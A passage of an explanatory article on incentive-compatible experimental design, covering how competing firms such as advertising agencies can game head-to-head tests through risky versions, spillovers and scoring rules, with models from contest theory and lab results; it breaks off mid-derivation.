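# Testing competitors who want to win the test: incentive-compatible experimental design

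## Why is it hard to test competitors who want to win?

Incentive-compatible experimental design, which draws on statistics and game theory, deals with experiments that compare people or firms who gain from a high result and can change what they deliver to get one. *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (Toulis, Parkes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea with a case from marketing. A company wants to know which of two agencies has the better algorithm for running an advertising campaign. It randomly divides potential customers between the agencies, counts the conversions (such as purchases) over two weeks, and promises the winner a one-year contract.

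The company cares about how each agency would perform over the year, but it observes only two weeks in which both were trying to win a contract, and those weeks could mislead it. An agency that expects to lose with its usual methods may switch to a more aggressive campaign and hope to get lucky. Where customers talk to one another, an agency may also get credit for sales that its rival's campaign led to. Randomisation is the usual safeguard against a misleading comparison, but here it only determines which customers each agency gets and doesn't control what the agency does with them.

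### What an ordinary randomised experiment does

The *units* of an experiment are the people or things that receive a treatment and whose outcomes the experimenter measures. Toulis and colleagues use a flu shot trial as their example of an ordinary experiment. A drug company recruits volunteers, gives a random half of them a new shot and the other half the shot already on the market, and records who catches flu in the next three months. Each volunteer has two *potential outcomes*, one under each shot, and the difference between them is the effect of the new shot on that person. The experimenter can observe only one of them for each volunteer, so they estimate the average effect instead, by comparing the two groups.

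How reliable that comparison is depends on how the units ended up in their groups. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with 500 simulated patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with a mean effect of about −0.5. One doctor knows every patient's individual effect and treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. The treated patients end up 2.17 points better off than the untreated ones, which wrongly suggests that the treatment helps on average. Another doctor knows nothing about the individual effects and flips a coin for each patient. The difference is then −0.55, close to the true mean effect, because the coin flip is unrelated to how the patient would fare with or without the treatment.

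Chance can still put more old people, who are more vulnerable to flu, into one group than the other. Experimenters therefore sort units into *blocks* of similar age, occupation or other background and randomise within each block, following the rule of thumb "block what you can and randomize what you cannot". Blocking removes the variation between blocks from the error of the estimate. The gain in precision depends on how well the background variable predicts the outcome. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, blocking can make the estimate less precise if the variable doesn't predict the outcome and the sample is small.

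### Two assumptions, and how a contest breaks them

All of this assumes that "the new shot" is a single treatment and that a volunteer's outcome depends only on that volunteer's own shot. The statistician Donald Rubin combined these two conditions in 1980 as the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes Rubin's 1986 wording, which requires a unit's outcome under a treatment to be the same whatever mechanism assigned the treatment and whatever treatments the other units receive. This is a strong assumption in the marketing case, because a customer would have to respond to an agency the same way whether the agency arrived through a contest or a signed contract.

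One half of SUTVA rules out *hidden versions* of a treatment, such as strong and weak batches of the flu shot under one label. This condition is hard to meet in ordinary research too. Teachers deliver the same new curriculum in different ways. "Lowering body mass index" may mean diet, exercise or surgery, which have quite different effects on life span, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* regards it as an ill-defined treatment. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) warns that ignoring versions can give ambiguous results that do not carry over to other settings. One repair is to treat the label as a compound of its versions and estimate the effect of the compound, which is reasonable where the mixture of versions will stay roughly as it was in the study. The advertising company cannot count on that, because the reason for the mixture (a contract to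 win) disappears when the test ends.

It is tempting to think that randomisation must take care of versions as well. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, show why it need not. In surgery, they say, a patient's genes are background, while the skill of the particular surgeon is a version of the treatment. For each person they take the chance of a good outcome when the treatment comes about naturally, and subtract the chance when somebody imposes it. They do the same for the absence of treatment, subtract the one gap from the other, and average over the population. The result is a number K. A large randomised trial removes the bias from background differences, and what remains is

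$$\text{true effect} = \text{measured difference} - K.$$

K may be negligible in a trial with tight control and blinding. Otherwise the analyst has to supply a value for it from knowledge of the subject, because it can't be estimated from the trial's data. For surgeons, that means knowledge of surgery. If an agency picks its version after learning how the company will score it, the analyst would also have to know what the agency stands to gain and how far it would go to get it.

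The other half of SUTVA rules out *interference* between units. It fails for the flu shot if some of a volunteer's friends get the vaccine, because their vaccination protects the volunteer even if the volunteer isn't vaccinated. It fails for advertising if people hear about a product from friends who saw the advert. Nobody intends this kind of interference, but in a contest each competitor can choose a version partly for its effect on the rival's customers. Toulis and colleagues use the term *strategic interference* for cases where one competitor's choice changes the outcomes that make up another's score.

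A 2016 lawsuit suggests what this might look like in business, though no court established the facts. Criteo and SteelHouse both sold retargeting, which is advertising aimed at people who have already visited a shop's website. According to Criteo's complaint, as reported in Business Insider's *Ad tech company Criteo says its rival SteelHouse ran a 'counterfeit click fraud scheme'* (2016), the shoe retailer TOMS ran a head-to-head test of the two firms and SteelHouse won. Criteo had the test rerun between November 2015 and January 2016, and SteelHouse won again. Many advertisers credit a sale to whichever firm served the last advert the customer clicked. Criteo alleged that SteelHouse used code to fake clicks. It said the fake clicks came within seconds of real clicks on Criteo's adverts, too soon for a shopper to have found a second advert on another site.

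SteelHouse denied it and countersued. Business Insider's *The 'click fraud' legal battle between ad tech giant Criteo and rival SteelHouse* reported SteelHouse's counterclaim that it was Criteo that inflated clicks, 52% of which supposedly had no attributable source. On 1 November Criteo (2016) announced that both firms had dropped their claims. The case is therefore not evidence that either firm cheated, but it does show how both assumptions could fail together. On Criteo's account, TOMS did not know what it was getting under SteelHouse's name, and Criteo or somebody else lost the sales that SteelHouse gained in the scoring. Running the test twice would not have helped, because the scoring rule and the prize were still there the second time.

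### The test as a game

When competitors choose what to deliver, the experiment is a game as well as a measurement. Toulis, Parkes and colleagues (2018) describe this game in five steps in the revised version of their paper. The players are the *competitors* (called agents in contract theory), and the *experimenter* (the principal) writes the rules.

1. The experimenter takes $m$ units and $n$ competitors and assigns $k = m/n$ units to each competitor at random. $Z_u = i$ means that unit $u$ goes to competitor $i$, and $\mathbf{Z}$ is the whole list of assignments.
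2. Each competitor $i$ picks a *version* $A_i$ of its treatment from the set $\mathcal{A}_i$ of versions it is able to deliver. All of them choose at the same time, and each gives one version to all its units. The experimenter does not see the choices, which together make up the list $\mathbf{A}$.
3. The experimenter measures an outcome on every unit. The potential outcome $Y_u(\mathbf{Z}, \mathbf{A})$ may depend on all the assignments and all the versions.
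4. From the observed outcomes the experimenter computes a *score* $\phi_i$ for each competitor, for example the average outcome of its units.
5. The competitor with the highest score wins.

The experimenter controls two things in this sequence, the rule for assigning units and the rule for computing scores. Together, these rules form the *design* $\mathcal{D}$. If each competitor had only one version to offer, there would be nothing to choose in the second step, and the game would reduce to a classical experiment.

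Toulis and colleagues illustrate the notation with four students and two agencies, each of which can advertise by phone or through social media. Students 1 and 2 are close friends, and so are students 3 and 4. Suppose agency 1 uses the phone, agency 2 uses social media, and the students buy as follows.

| Student | Agency | Version | Purchases under agency 1 | Purchases under agency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
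| 1 | 1 | phone | 0 | not observed |
| 2 | 2 | social media | not observed | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | phone | 4 | not observed |
| 4 | 2 | social media | not observed | 1 |
| Average | | | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Agency 1 sold twice as much per student, but this doesn't show that the company should hire it. The difference could be due to chance. If every student would have bought the same number of items from either agency, whichever agency was assigned student 3 would have won. Testing more students would fix this problem, but not the other two. In both pairs of friends, the two friends were assigned to different agencies, so student 2 may have bought something because of the phone call to student 1. The company also does not know whether agency 1 would still use the phone once it had a contract.

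Each student also has many more unobserved potential outcomes than in a classical experiment. Under SUTVA, each student would have two potential outcomes, one per agency. Here, four students can be divided evenly in six ways, and there are four combinations of versions, so each student has 24 potential outcomes, of which the experiment reveals one.

### What the experimenter wants to know

To say what a good design would be, one has to fix what the company is looking for, separately from what it can measure. The starting point is the *performance* of a version:

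$$\chi(\alpha_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_u(\mathbf{Z},\mathbf{A}) \mid \mathbf{A} = \alpha_i\mathbf{1},\; Z_u = i\,\right].$$

The expression $\mathbf{A} = \alpha_i\mathbf{1}$ describes an imaginary test in which a replica of competitor $i$ replaces every rival, so they all deliver the same version $\alpha_i$. Performance is the average outcome on a unit in that test. The replicas reproduce the situation after the real test if competitor $i$ wins. It would have the market to itself, so every customer and all their friends would get its version. Performance therefore includes the effects of word of mouth between customers.

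A competitor's *natural action* is the version with the highest performance, and its *quality* is the performance it reaches there:

$$A_i^\star = \arg\max_{\alpha_i \in \mathcal{A}_i} \chi(\alpha_i), \qquad \chi_i^\star = \chi(A_i^\star).$$

The company is looking for the competitor with the largest $\chi_i^\star$. An experimenter who worries about bad months could use the median outcome instead of the average, or divide the average by the standard deviation, and the natural action would change accordingly.

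Suppose that agency 1, working alone, would sell 1.2 items per student by phone and 1.5 through social media, while agency 2 would sell 1.4 by phone and 1.0 through social media. Agency 1's natural action is then social media, with a quality of 1.5, and agency 2's is the phone, with a quality of 1.4, so the company should hire agency 1. In the table, however, each agency used its weaker method. Leaving word of mouth aside, a company that ran such a test with a million students would compare 1.2 with 1.0 and choose the right agency by accident. If agency 2 went back to the phone and agency 1 did not, the company would compare 1.2 with 1.4 and almost certainly hire the wrong agency, even with a million students.

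Why would an agency ever deliver its weaker version? Because its aim in the test is to win, and the version most likely to win may be another one, for instance a campaign with a lower average and wilder results. Write $\mathbf{A}_{-i}$ for the versions that everyone except $i$ has chosen. The *winning probability* of competitor $i$ is

$$P_i(\alpha_i, \mathbf{A}_{-i} \mid \mathcal{D}) = \Pr\left(i \text{ has the highest score} \mid \alpha_i, \mathbf{A}_{-i}, \mathcal{D}\right),$$

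where the randomness comes from the assignment and from the outcomes themselves. A design is *incentive-compatible* if

$$P_i(A_i^\star, \mathbf{A}_{-i} \mid \mathcal{D}) \;>\; P_i(\alpha_i, \mathbf{A}_{-i} \mid \mathcal{D}) \quad \text{whenever } \alpha_i \neq A_i^\star,$$

for every competitor $i$ and every $\mathbf{A}_{-i}$.

In an incentive-compatible design, each competitor has the best chance of winning if it delivers the version it would deliver without a contest, whatever its rivals do. Game theorists call such a choice a *dominant strategy*. This standard is demanding but useful, because neither a competitor nor the experimenter has to guess what the other competitors are doing.

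A design is incentive-compatible when the probability of winning rises with performance, so that any change that improves a competitor's chances also improves what the company would get. A lottery that ignored the outcomes would not qualify, because every version would have the same chance of winning and an agency would have no reason either to take its natural action or to leave it. Incentive compatibility does not guarantee that the best competitor wins. With four students, for example, the better agency can still lose by chance. The probability that the highest-quality competitor wins is the *power* of the design, and among incentive-compatible designs an experimenter would prefer one with more power.

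This set-up makes two questionable simplifications. The first is that competitors care only about winning, so an expensive campaign is as attractive to them as a cheap one with the same chance of success. Real agencies have budgets, and a narrow defeat may still impress other clients. The second, more serious simplification is that Toulis and colleagues assume a competitor without rivals takes its natural action, meaning it does its best for the client. An agency with a fixed fee and a year's security might do less. Incentive compatibility makes the test informative about what an agency *can* do when it works in the client's interest, but whether it keeps doing so depends on the contract.

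### How this differs from mechanism design

"Incentive-compatible" is a term from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people reveal what they know. The standard example is an auction. The seller wants to know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and the bidders want to pay little, but well-chosen rules make it in their interest to bid the true value. Toulis and colleagues give three reasons why results from auction theory are hard to apply to a contest between agencies, even though the two problems are similar.

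Unlike a bidder, who keeps private how much the painting is worth to them, an agency keeps its quality private. The experimenter is therefore trying to find out what will happen to customers rather than what someone wants.

The marketing contest also lacks the side payments that mechanism design can use. Much of mechanism design's strength comes from these payments, because people are less likely to exaggerate when claiming more means paying more. In the contest, the winner gets the contract and the loser gets nothing, so the scoring rule and the assignment of units alone must create the incentives that prices create in an auction.

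Finally, the company can't rely on asking the agencies how good they are, as a mechanism designer usually could. The revelation principle lets a designer consider only schemes in which people report their private information directly and have no reason to lie. But with no payments at stake, both agencies would say they are excellent. The company has to judge them by what they do, and it can't observe that directly. It sees only purchases, which also depend on chance and possibly on the rival, so an agency can mislead it without saying anything false.

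### When the people who receive the treatment are strategic

In the marketing case, only the firms that deliver the treatment act strategically. The customers are passive and either buy or don't. In much of the earlier work on incentives in experiments, the strategic actors are instead the units that receive the treatment. Economists have compared auction formats, for example, where the formats are the treatments and the bidders are the units.

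Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg (2010), in *Selective Trials*, study recipients whose effort the experimenter cannot see. Their running example is a product for treating drinking water. A household that gets the product has to remember to use it, put up with the taste, and refuse untreated water when away from home. In their simplest model the product helps only those who make this effort, and people make it only if they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble. An ordinary randomised trial then measures

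$$\text{average effect} = R \times \text{share of recipients who make the effort},$$

where $R$ is the benefit to someone who uses the product properly. Suppose that a trial finds an improvement of 10 percentage points in the chance of staying healthy. Perhaps the product is worth 10 points and everybody used it. Or it is worth 40 points and only a quarter of the households believed in it enough to bother. The trial cannot tell these apart, although the first calls for a better product and the second for better information. Worse, if households learn from the disappointing average that the product does little, they will go on neglecting it.

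To address this, Chassang and colleagues let people influence their own chance of treatment at a cost, which is why they call the trials selective. Each household states the most it would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated sum, the household gets the product and pays that price. Otherwise, it joins the control group and pays nothing. Stating one's true value is a dominant strategy because the statement affects whether the household buys but not the price. The random price also puts some households of each stated value into treatment and others into control, so the experimenter can still make a randomised comparison among households that stated the same value. In the simple model, only people who intend to use the product properly will pay anything for it, and the effect among them is $R$.

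The trick fails if the product does some good even without effort, since a household may then pay for it without intending to make any. Chassang and colleagues propose two richer designs. In a blind trial, with a placebo for the control group, the experimenter tells people their probability of having the real product. If that probability is low enough, nobody finds the effort worthwhile, and the difference between treated and untreated people shows what the product does without effort. Where no ethical placebo exists, the experimenter can use money instead. Insurance that fully compensates people for falling ill removes their reason to make an effort, while a bonus for staying healthy strengthens it. Comparing people under different terms separates the benefit of the product alone from the benefit that depends on effort.

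A mechanism that gives people a strict incentive to state their true value has to treat those with high values more often. This leaves few treated people with low values, which makes estimates from a small sample less precise. An experimenter can make the odds of treatment more equal, but that weakens the incentive to tell the truth. Willingness to pay may also be a poor guide to whether people will use a product. Chassang and colleagues contrast a field study in which the two were correlated with another in which most people would pay little and willingness to pay was a weak predictor of use.

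Selective trials and the marketing contest both involve hidden action and aim for dominant strategies. They also overlap somewhat, since Chassang and colleagues mention plant managers who try out a new way of organising production and so deliver a treatment as much as they receive one. But the households in selective trials have no rival to beat. Their problem is mistaken beliefs, and the experimenter can use prices to reveal those beliefs. An agency in the marketing contest may know what it can do and have every reason to hide it from the company, which has no price to set.

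### What a competitor can manipulate

In the basic game a competitor chooses one thing, the version. Real tests leave room for more:

- Risk. A competitor can deliver a version with a lower average and a wider spread of results.
- Spillovers. It can live off the effects of a rival's work, or hold back work that would help the rival's units.
- Entry. It can stay out of tests that it expects to lose.
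- Subjects. It can steer the test towards the units on which it does best.
- Effort over time. It can work hard while early results decide who gets more units, and ease off later.
- Number of entries. It can submit many versions, or several near-identical copies of one, and let the luckiest count.
- Preparation. It can train for the particular test, in ways that do nothing for the work the test stands for.
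- The evaluator. It can choose, pay or put pressure on whoever computes the score.

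## When does a weaker competitor gain by taking risks?

A competitor that expects to lose can look for a version with less predictable results. Toulis and colleagues work out when this helps, for two competitors whose customers do not influence one another. The profit from each customer of competitor $i$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and choosing a version means choosing $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$. The natural action is the version with the highest mean, and each competitor's score is the average profit from its $k$ customers.

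An average of $k$ independent profits has the same mean as a single profit but only $1/k$ of the variance. The difference between the two scores therefore has mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and variance $(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/k$. Competitor 1 wins if the difference is positive, which has probability

$$P_1 = \Phi\left(\sqrt{k}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so that $\Phi(0) = 1/2$.

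If competitor 1 is behind, the fraction is negative. More variance brings it closer to zero and raises competitor 1's probability of winning towards one half, but variance alone can't make the weaker competitor the favourite. If competitor 1 is ahead, more variance lowers that probability towards one half.

In their example, competitor 1 has two versions, one with mean 1.5 and variance 100, the other with mean 2 and variance 20. Its rival has only one, with mean 9 and variance 1. The natural action is the version with mean 2. With one customer each, it wins with probability 0.063, while the riskier version wins with probability 0.228. The company would get less from the riskier version, and the better agency's chance of winning falls from 0.94 to 0.77. (Toulis and colleagues print 0.364 and 0.12 for the two probabilities, but these don't follow from their formula for any $k$. One customer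 each already gives lower figures, and every further customer lowers them again.)

The weaker competitor gains from a risky version whenever it increases the standard deviation of the difference by a larger factor than the gap in means. Here the risky version widens the gap from 7 to 7.5 but more than doubles the standard deviation, from 4.6 to 10.0. Competitor 1 would even prefer a version that lost 6 per customer on average, as long as its variance was 100. But against a weak rival with mean 0 and variance 1, the natural action wins with probability 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the risky version with mean 1.5. So competitor 1 has no dominant strategy, and the design is not incentive-compatible.

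The stronger competitor, by contrast, is tempted to reduce risk. Suppose higher profits come with much higher risk, so that $\sigma_i^2 = \mu_i^4$, and the rival delivers a mean of 1. An agency that could reach a mean of 4 then does best by delivering about 2.1. With 25 customers each, this raises its chance of winning from 0.83 to 0.89. The right agency probably wins, but the company sees only about half the mean profit that agency could deliver.

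### What a larger sample changes

Testing more customers lowers competitor 1's chance of beating the strong rival but doesn't change its preference for the risky version. With four customers each, its chance falls to 0.068 with the risky version and 0.001 with the natural action. It would still prefer the risky version with a million customers, because $\sqrt{k}$ multiplies the fraction for both versions and cancels when competitor 1 compares them.

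If the company only wants to know which agency is better, this may be good enough, since the better one almost always wins a large test of this kind. But between close rivals, the gain from gambling can grow with the size of the test before it shrinks. Suppose the rival has mean 2.5 and variance 1, and competitor 1 chooses between its natural action, which still has mean 2 and variance 20, and a version with mean 1.9 and variance 100. With one customer each, gambling raises its chance of winning only from 0.457 to 0.476. With 100 customers each, it raises the chance from 0.14 to 0.28, and with 1,000 from almost nothing to 0.03.

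All of this assumes that customers' outcomes are independent. Many gambles in advertising are different, because a slogan that falls flat with one customer will probably fall flat with the rest. To allow for this, add to every outcome of competitor $i$ a common shock with mean zero and variance $\tau_i^2$. The winning probability becomes

$$P_1 = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2 + (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/k}}\right).$$

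Testing more customers shrinks only the last term under the root. If the variance of 100 in the first example came entirely from a common shock, the risky version would win with probability 0.23 however many customers the company tested, while the natural action's chance of winning would go to zero as that number grew. An agency that is far behind therefore has reason to look for a campaign that succeeds or fails everywhere at once. To average out the shock, the company would have to repeat the test, perhaps in different cities or seasons, and this would work only if the shock differed between tests.

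### When gambling has a price

The formula puts no limit on the variance a competitor can choose. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) note in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* that if variance is free and unlimited, weak competitors increase it without end, and the contest becomes a lottery that each of the $n$ competitors wins with probability $1/n$. They therefore study a model in which the gamble is limited. A competitor that plays safe gets a moderate score if it is weak and a higher score if it is strong. Either type can instead try for a top score that beats both, but it ends up at the bottom if it fails. The attempt succeeds with probability $x$ for a weak competitor and $y$ for a strong one, where $y > x$. Each competitor knows its own strength, but about its rivals it knows only the share of strong competitors in the pool they come from.

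Suppose $x = 0.3$, $y = 0.4$, and two competitors are drawn from a pool in which 35% are strong. A weak competitor that plays safe beats another weak one half the time and never beats a strong one, so it wins with probability 0.65/2 = 0.325, which is more than the 0.3 it would get by gambling. So nobody gambles, and a strong competitor wins if at least one of the two is strong, which happens with probability 0.58.

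If the pool improves so that 45% are strong, playing safe would give a weak competitor only a 0.275 chance of winning. The weak ones therefore gamble, and the probability of a strong winner falls to 0.55. Adding a third competitor from the original pool instead also makes the weak ones gamble, and lowers that probability further, to 0.43, although the chance that at least one of the three is strong rises to 0.73. Hvide and Kristiansen conclude that an experimenter may choose better by limiting the number of competitors or even their quality. But they show only that this can happen. With other values of $x$ and $y$, a third competitor or a better pool helps.

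Real competitors can often control their gambles more finely than this. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which a railway company looked for the best locomotive. One entry, Cycloped, was powered by a horse, which made it fairly predictable. Another, Novelty, could have been exceptionally powerful or could have failed spectacularly. Rocket, which combined several recent innovations, won.

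Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, let each competitor choose any distribution of scores with no score below zero and a fixed average, which is higher for strong competitors than for weak ones. Because gambling doesn't change a competitor's average, it harms the client only by making the choice of winner less reliable. Since scores can't go below zero, a competitor that wants to score very high some of the time has to score close to zero more often, and then it loses even to weak rivals.

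Whether this sacrifice is worth making depends on how far weak competitors are behind strong ones. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives two examples with two competitors, each equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong competitors average 5 in both examples.

- If weak competitors average 1, they spread their scores evenly between 0 and 2, while the strong spread theirs between 2 and 8. A weak competitor never beats a strong one, but it wins half its contests with other weak ones, or a quarter overall. It could instead copy a strong rival's distribution one time in five and score zero otherwise. A strong competitor wins three quarters of the time, so this would give it only 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
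- If weak competitors average 2, they can afford to copy a strong rival two times in five. This would give 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, which is better than a quarter, so they no longer concede. In the resulting equilibrium, the weak win with probability 2/7 and the strong with probability 5/7.

The winner is strong with probability 0.75 in the first example, the highest possible in any contest between these competitors, and 0.71 in the second. Noe and Fang (2015), in *Skewing the odds*, had already concluded more generally that weak competitors do not always gamble and that selection is perfect if the two abilities are far enough apart.

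Whether a weak competitor should gamble or concede depends on what it knows about its rival. In Fang and Noe's model, conceding makes sense for a weak competitor because its rival may be weak too. An agency that knows its only rival is much better gains nothing by conceding, which is why the competitor that was far behind in this section's first example had good reason to gamble. Two agencies that have watched each other's campaigns for years are probably closer to that example, so a wide gap between them does little to discourage the weaker one from gambling.

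Fang and Noe also find that there is a limit to what more competitors can add. Once the weak have started to challenge the strong, the probability that the winner is strong is

$$\frac{\theta r}{\theta r + 1 - \theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of strong competitors and $r$ is the strong average divided by the weak one. The number of competitors doesn't appear. With averages of 5 and 2 and equal shares, ten competitors almost certainly include a strong one, but the winner is still strong only 71% of the time. New competitors from a poorer pool can even make the winner worse.

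The formula also doesn't include the number of places. If ten such competitors want one contract, the company could therefore approve the five with the highest scores and draw the winner from them by lottery. The winner would still be strong with probability 0.71, but competitors would aim for scores from 0 to 7 instead of 0 to 35, because they would no longer need an extreme score. Fang and Noe suggest this for university admissions with many more applicants than places. It works because gambling has already removed the extra information about ability from the top ranks. Where competitors have few ways to gamble, finishing first is better evidence of ability than finishing fifth, and a lottery would discard that information.

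### Gambling and effort

So far each competitor's ability has been fixed, but competitors may also choose how hard to work. In Hans Hvide's 2002 model, they choose as much variance as they can and as little effort as possible. An earlier version of *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022) reaches a different result. It assumes that effort sets the average score and that no gamble can take the score below zero, so a competitor that does little work has little to gamble with.

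Kim and colleagues compare this contest with one in which gambling is impossible and the hardest worker always wins. Without gambling, nobody can settle on one level of effort, since a rival would put in slightly more, so competitors have to vary their effort unpredictably. This is wasteful if each extra hour is harder than the last, because the same average effort would be easier at a steady level. Gambling lets effort stay steady while the score varies. It also weakens the reward for effort, but they prove that the benefit of steady effort outweighs this if there are enough competitors.

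If competitors are identical, the prize is worth 1 and the cost of effort is its square, gambling raises average effort only when there are at least six competitors. With $n$ competitors, average effort is $1/\sqrt{2n}$ with gambling and $2/(n+1)$ without. Gambling therefore raises effort from 0.18 to 0.22 when there are ten competitors, but lowers it from 0.67 to 0.50 when there are two. So a company that compares two agencies can't count on gambling to raise their effort.

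In the 2025 version, Kim and colleagues show that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort on average for a wide range of costs, but it also tends to spread scores out. A company that wants hard work during the test has reason to offer a single large prize, while one that wants to identify the best agency may do better by dividing the prize more evenly.

### What people do in experiments

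In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested whether people take gambles that lose on average to win a contest. They gave each of 240 students in Maastricht a project worth 15 points. Every quarter of a second, its value rose or fell by one point, and a fall was always more likely than a rise. Students could stop at any time within 90 seconds, and had to stop if the value reached zero. They played in pairs without seeing each other's project, and whoever stopped at the higher value won €1.50.

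Stopping at once preserves the most value on average, but it is easy to beat. If the chance of a rise is 47% and the rival stops at 15, a student who continues until the project reaches either 16 or zero wins about 87% of the time, even though the project's average final value is below 14.

The same students also played a lottery version without a rival, in which the chance of winning the prize was the final value divided by 30, capped at 100%. In this version, the best choice is always to stop at once. The table gives the results for the last five rounds of each version.

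| Chance of a rise | Contest: did not stop at once | Contest: average final value | Lottery: did not stop at once | Lottery: average final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 14.69 | 94.8% | 14.24 |
| 47.0% | 82.0% | 12.86 | 79.2% | 12.73 |
| 33.8% | 26.2% | 14.70 | 36.2% | 14.36 |

In the contest, the students behaved much as theory predicts. They lost the most value when the odds were moderately bad, because most of them declined very bad odds and lost little by accepting nearly even ones. An experimenter might therefore worry most about versions that are somewhat worse than the natural action, since competitors will avoid much worse ones anyway.

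But the results were almost the same in the lottery, where nobody had a rival to beat. Embrey and colleagues suggest that some students simply liked to gamble. So although the experiment is good evidence that people will gamble at a loss, it only weakly supports the claim that contests make them do it.

In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of the contest because they varied its rules. They asked 336 students in Wuhan to build a distribution of scores by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on the numbers from 0 to 50. The distribution's average could not exceed 9. A computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and awarded prizes by rank.

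Students chose riskier distributions when selection was tougher, as Fang and Noe's argument implies. The average standard deviation was 6.20 when two students competed for one large prize and 9.16 when four students did. When four students competed for three equal large prizes, it was 3.79. The theory also predicts that combining three two-person contests into one with six students and three large prizes would increase the spread, but it did not.

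The competitors in both of these experiments were equally able, so neither tests whether the weaker one gambles more. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, gave some students a head start over their competitors and let both sides choose between a safe and a risky strategy. The students mostly acted as the theory predicted, and those who were behind tended to take more risk. Their choices also depended on whether the two gambles were likely to succeed or fail together. If the gambles always succeed or fail together, a trailing competitor that makes the same gamble as the leader stays behind, so it needs a gamble that the leader isn't making.

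The theory has less support outside the laboratory. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* reports a natural experiment with professional teams, some of which started at a disadvantage, and finds no support for the prediction that trailing teams take more risk at the end. Perhaps the teams had few useful gambles, or misjudged their chances. The variance argument gives an agency a reason to gamble only if the agency knows it is behind. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, show in a model that competitors who overestimate their ability may take less risk than realistic ones, and may also work harder.

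## Can a different way of scoring remove the incentive to gamble?

When a company scores agencies by their average profit, an agency's choice of version affects both its mean score and how much that score varies by chance. Toulis and colleagues propose rescaling the score so that it varies equally whichever version the agency delivers. This would remove a weak agency's incentive to run a riskier campaign and a strong agency's incentive to run a safer one.

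The statistical method behind this proposal is sound, but it can't remove the incentive to gamble, because rescaling two scores rarely changes which is higher. Choosing the winner by lottery does remove that incentive, though the better agency then loses more often.

### The 2015 recipe

The experimenter first needs an *identifying statistic*, a number $T_i$ computed from the outcomes that estimates the performance $\chi(A_i)$ of the version competitor $i$ delivered. If customers don't influence one another, the average outcome works. In a large test, $T_i$ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $\chi(A_i)$ and variance $\sigma^2(A_i)/k$, where $\sigma^2(A_i)$ is the variance of a single outcome. The experimenter then chooses a function $f$ and uses $f(T_i)$ as the score.

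To find the variance of this score, Toulis and colleagues use the *delta method*, which relies on the fact that a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. As long as $T_i$ stays close to its mean $\chi$,

$$f(T_i) \approx f(\chi) + f'(\chi)\,(T_i - \chi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,f(T_i) \approx f'(\chi)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

If $\sigma$ depends only on performance, the experimenter can choose an $f$ whose slope is $1/\sigma$ at every point. The variance of the score is then about $1/k$ for every version. Statisticians call such a function a *variance-stabilising transformation* and use it, for example, to work out margins of error for counts, whose variance depends on the mean they are trying to estimate.

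- **Purchases.** Suppose the number of purchases per customer follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, in which the variance equals the mean $\lambda$. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{\lambda}$, and the function with slope $1/\sqrt{x}$ is $f(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$.
- **Profits with a steep price in risk.** Suppose the standard deviation of profit is the square of its mean, as in the earlier example of an agency that hid its quality. Then $\sigma = \mu^2$, and the function with slope $1/x^2$ is $f(x) = -1/x$. An average profit of 2 scores −0.5 and an average profit of 4 scores −0.25, so the higher profit still gets the higher score.

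The company has to know how variance depends on the mean. If an agency can choose between two versions with the same mean but different variances, no function of the average can make the variances equal.

Toulis and colleagues prove three theorems about such scores.

- Theorem 4.1 assumes that no competitor affects another's customers. If the score $f(T_i)$ has the same variance for every version, and the version with the highest performance also has the highest $f(\chi)$, the design is incentive-compatible.
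- Theorem 4.2 starts from a design that is already incentive-compatible and in which better versions have at least as much variance. It concludes that the variance-stabilising $f$ keeps the design incentive-compatible and makes it more powerful if $f$ is convex, or if $1/\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ are both convex functions of performance. (Only the second condition is much use. If $\sigma$ rises with performance, the slope $1/\sigma$ falls, so $f$ can't be convex.)
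- Theorem 3.1 is more general and also covers competitors who affect one another's customers. Let $v_{ij}$ be the variance of the difference between the scores of $i$ and $j$. The design is incentive-compatible if, against every rival $j$ and whatever the rivals deliver, competitor $i$'s natural action maximises

$$\frac{f(\chi(\alpha_i))}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}.$$

A few calculations with the normal distribution show that the scoring rule from the 2015 work doesn't make choosing the best version a dominant strategy, although *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) still describes it as doing so.

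### Theorem 3.1 leaves out the rival's score

Take the competitor that was far behind in the previous section. Its natural action has mean 2 and variance 20, its risky version has mean 1.5 and variance 100, and its rival has only one version, with mean 9 and variance 1. The score is the plain average, so $f(x) = x$. The expression in Theorem 3.1 (leaving out $k$, which affects both versions equally) is

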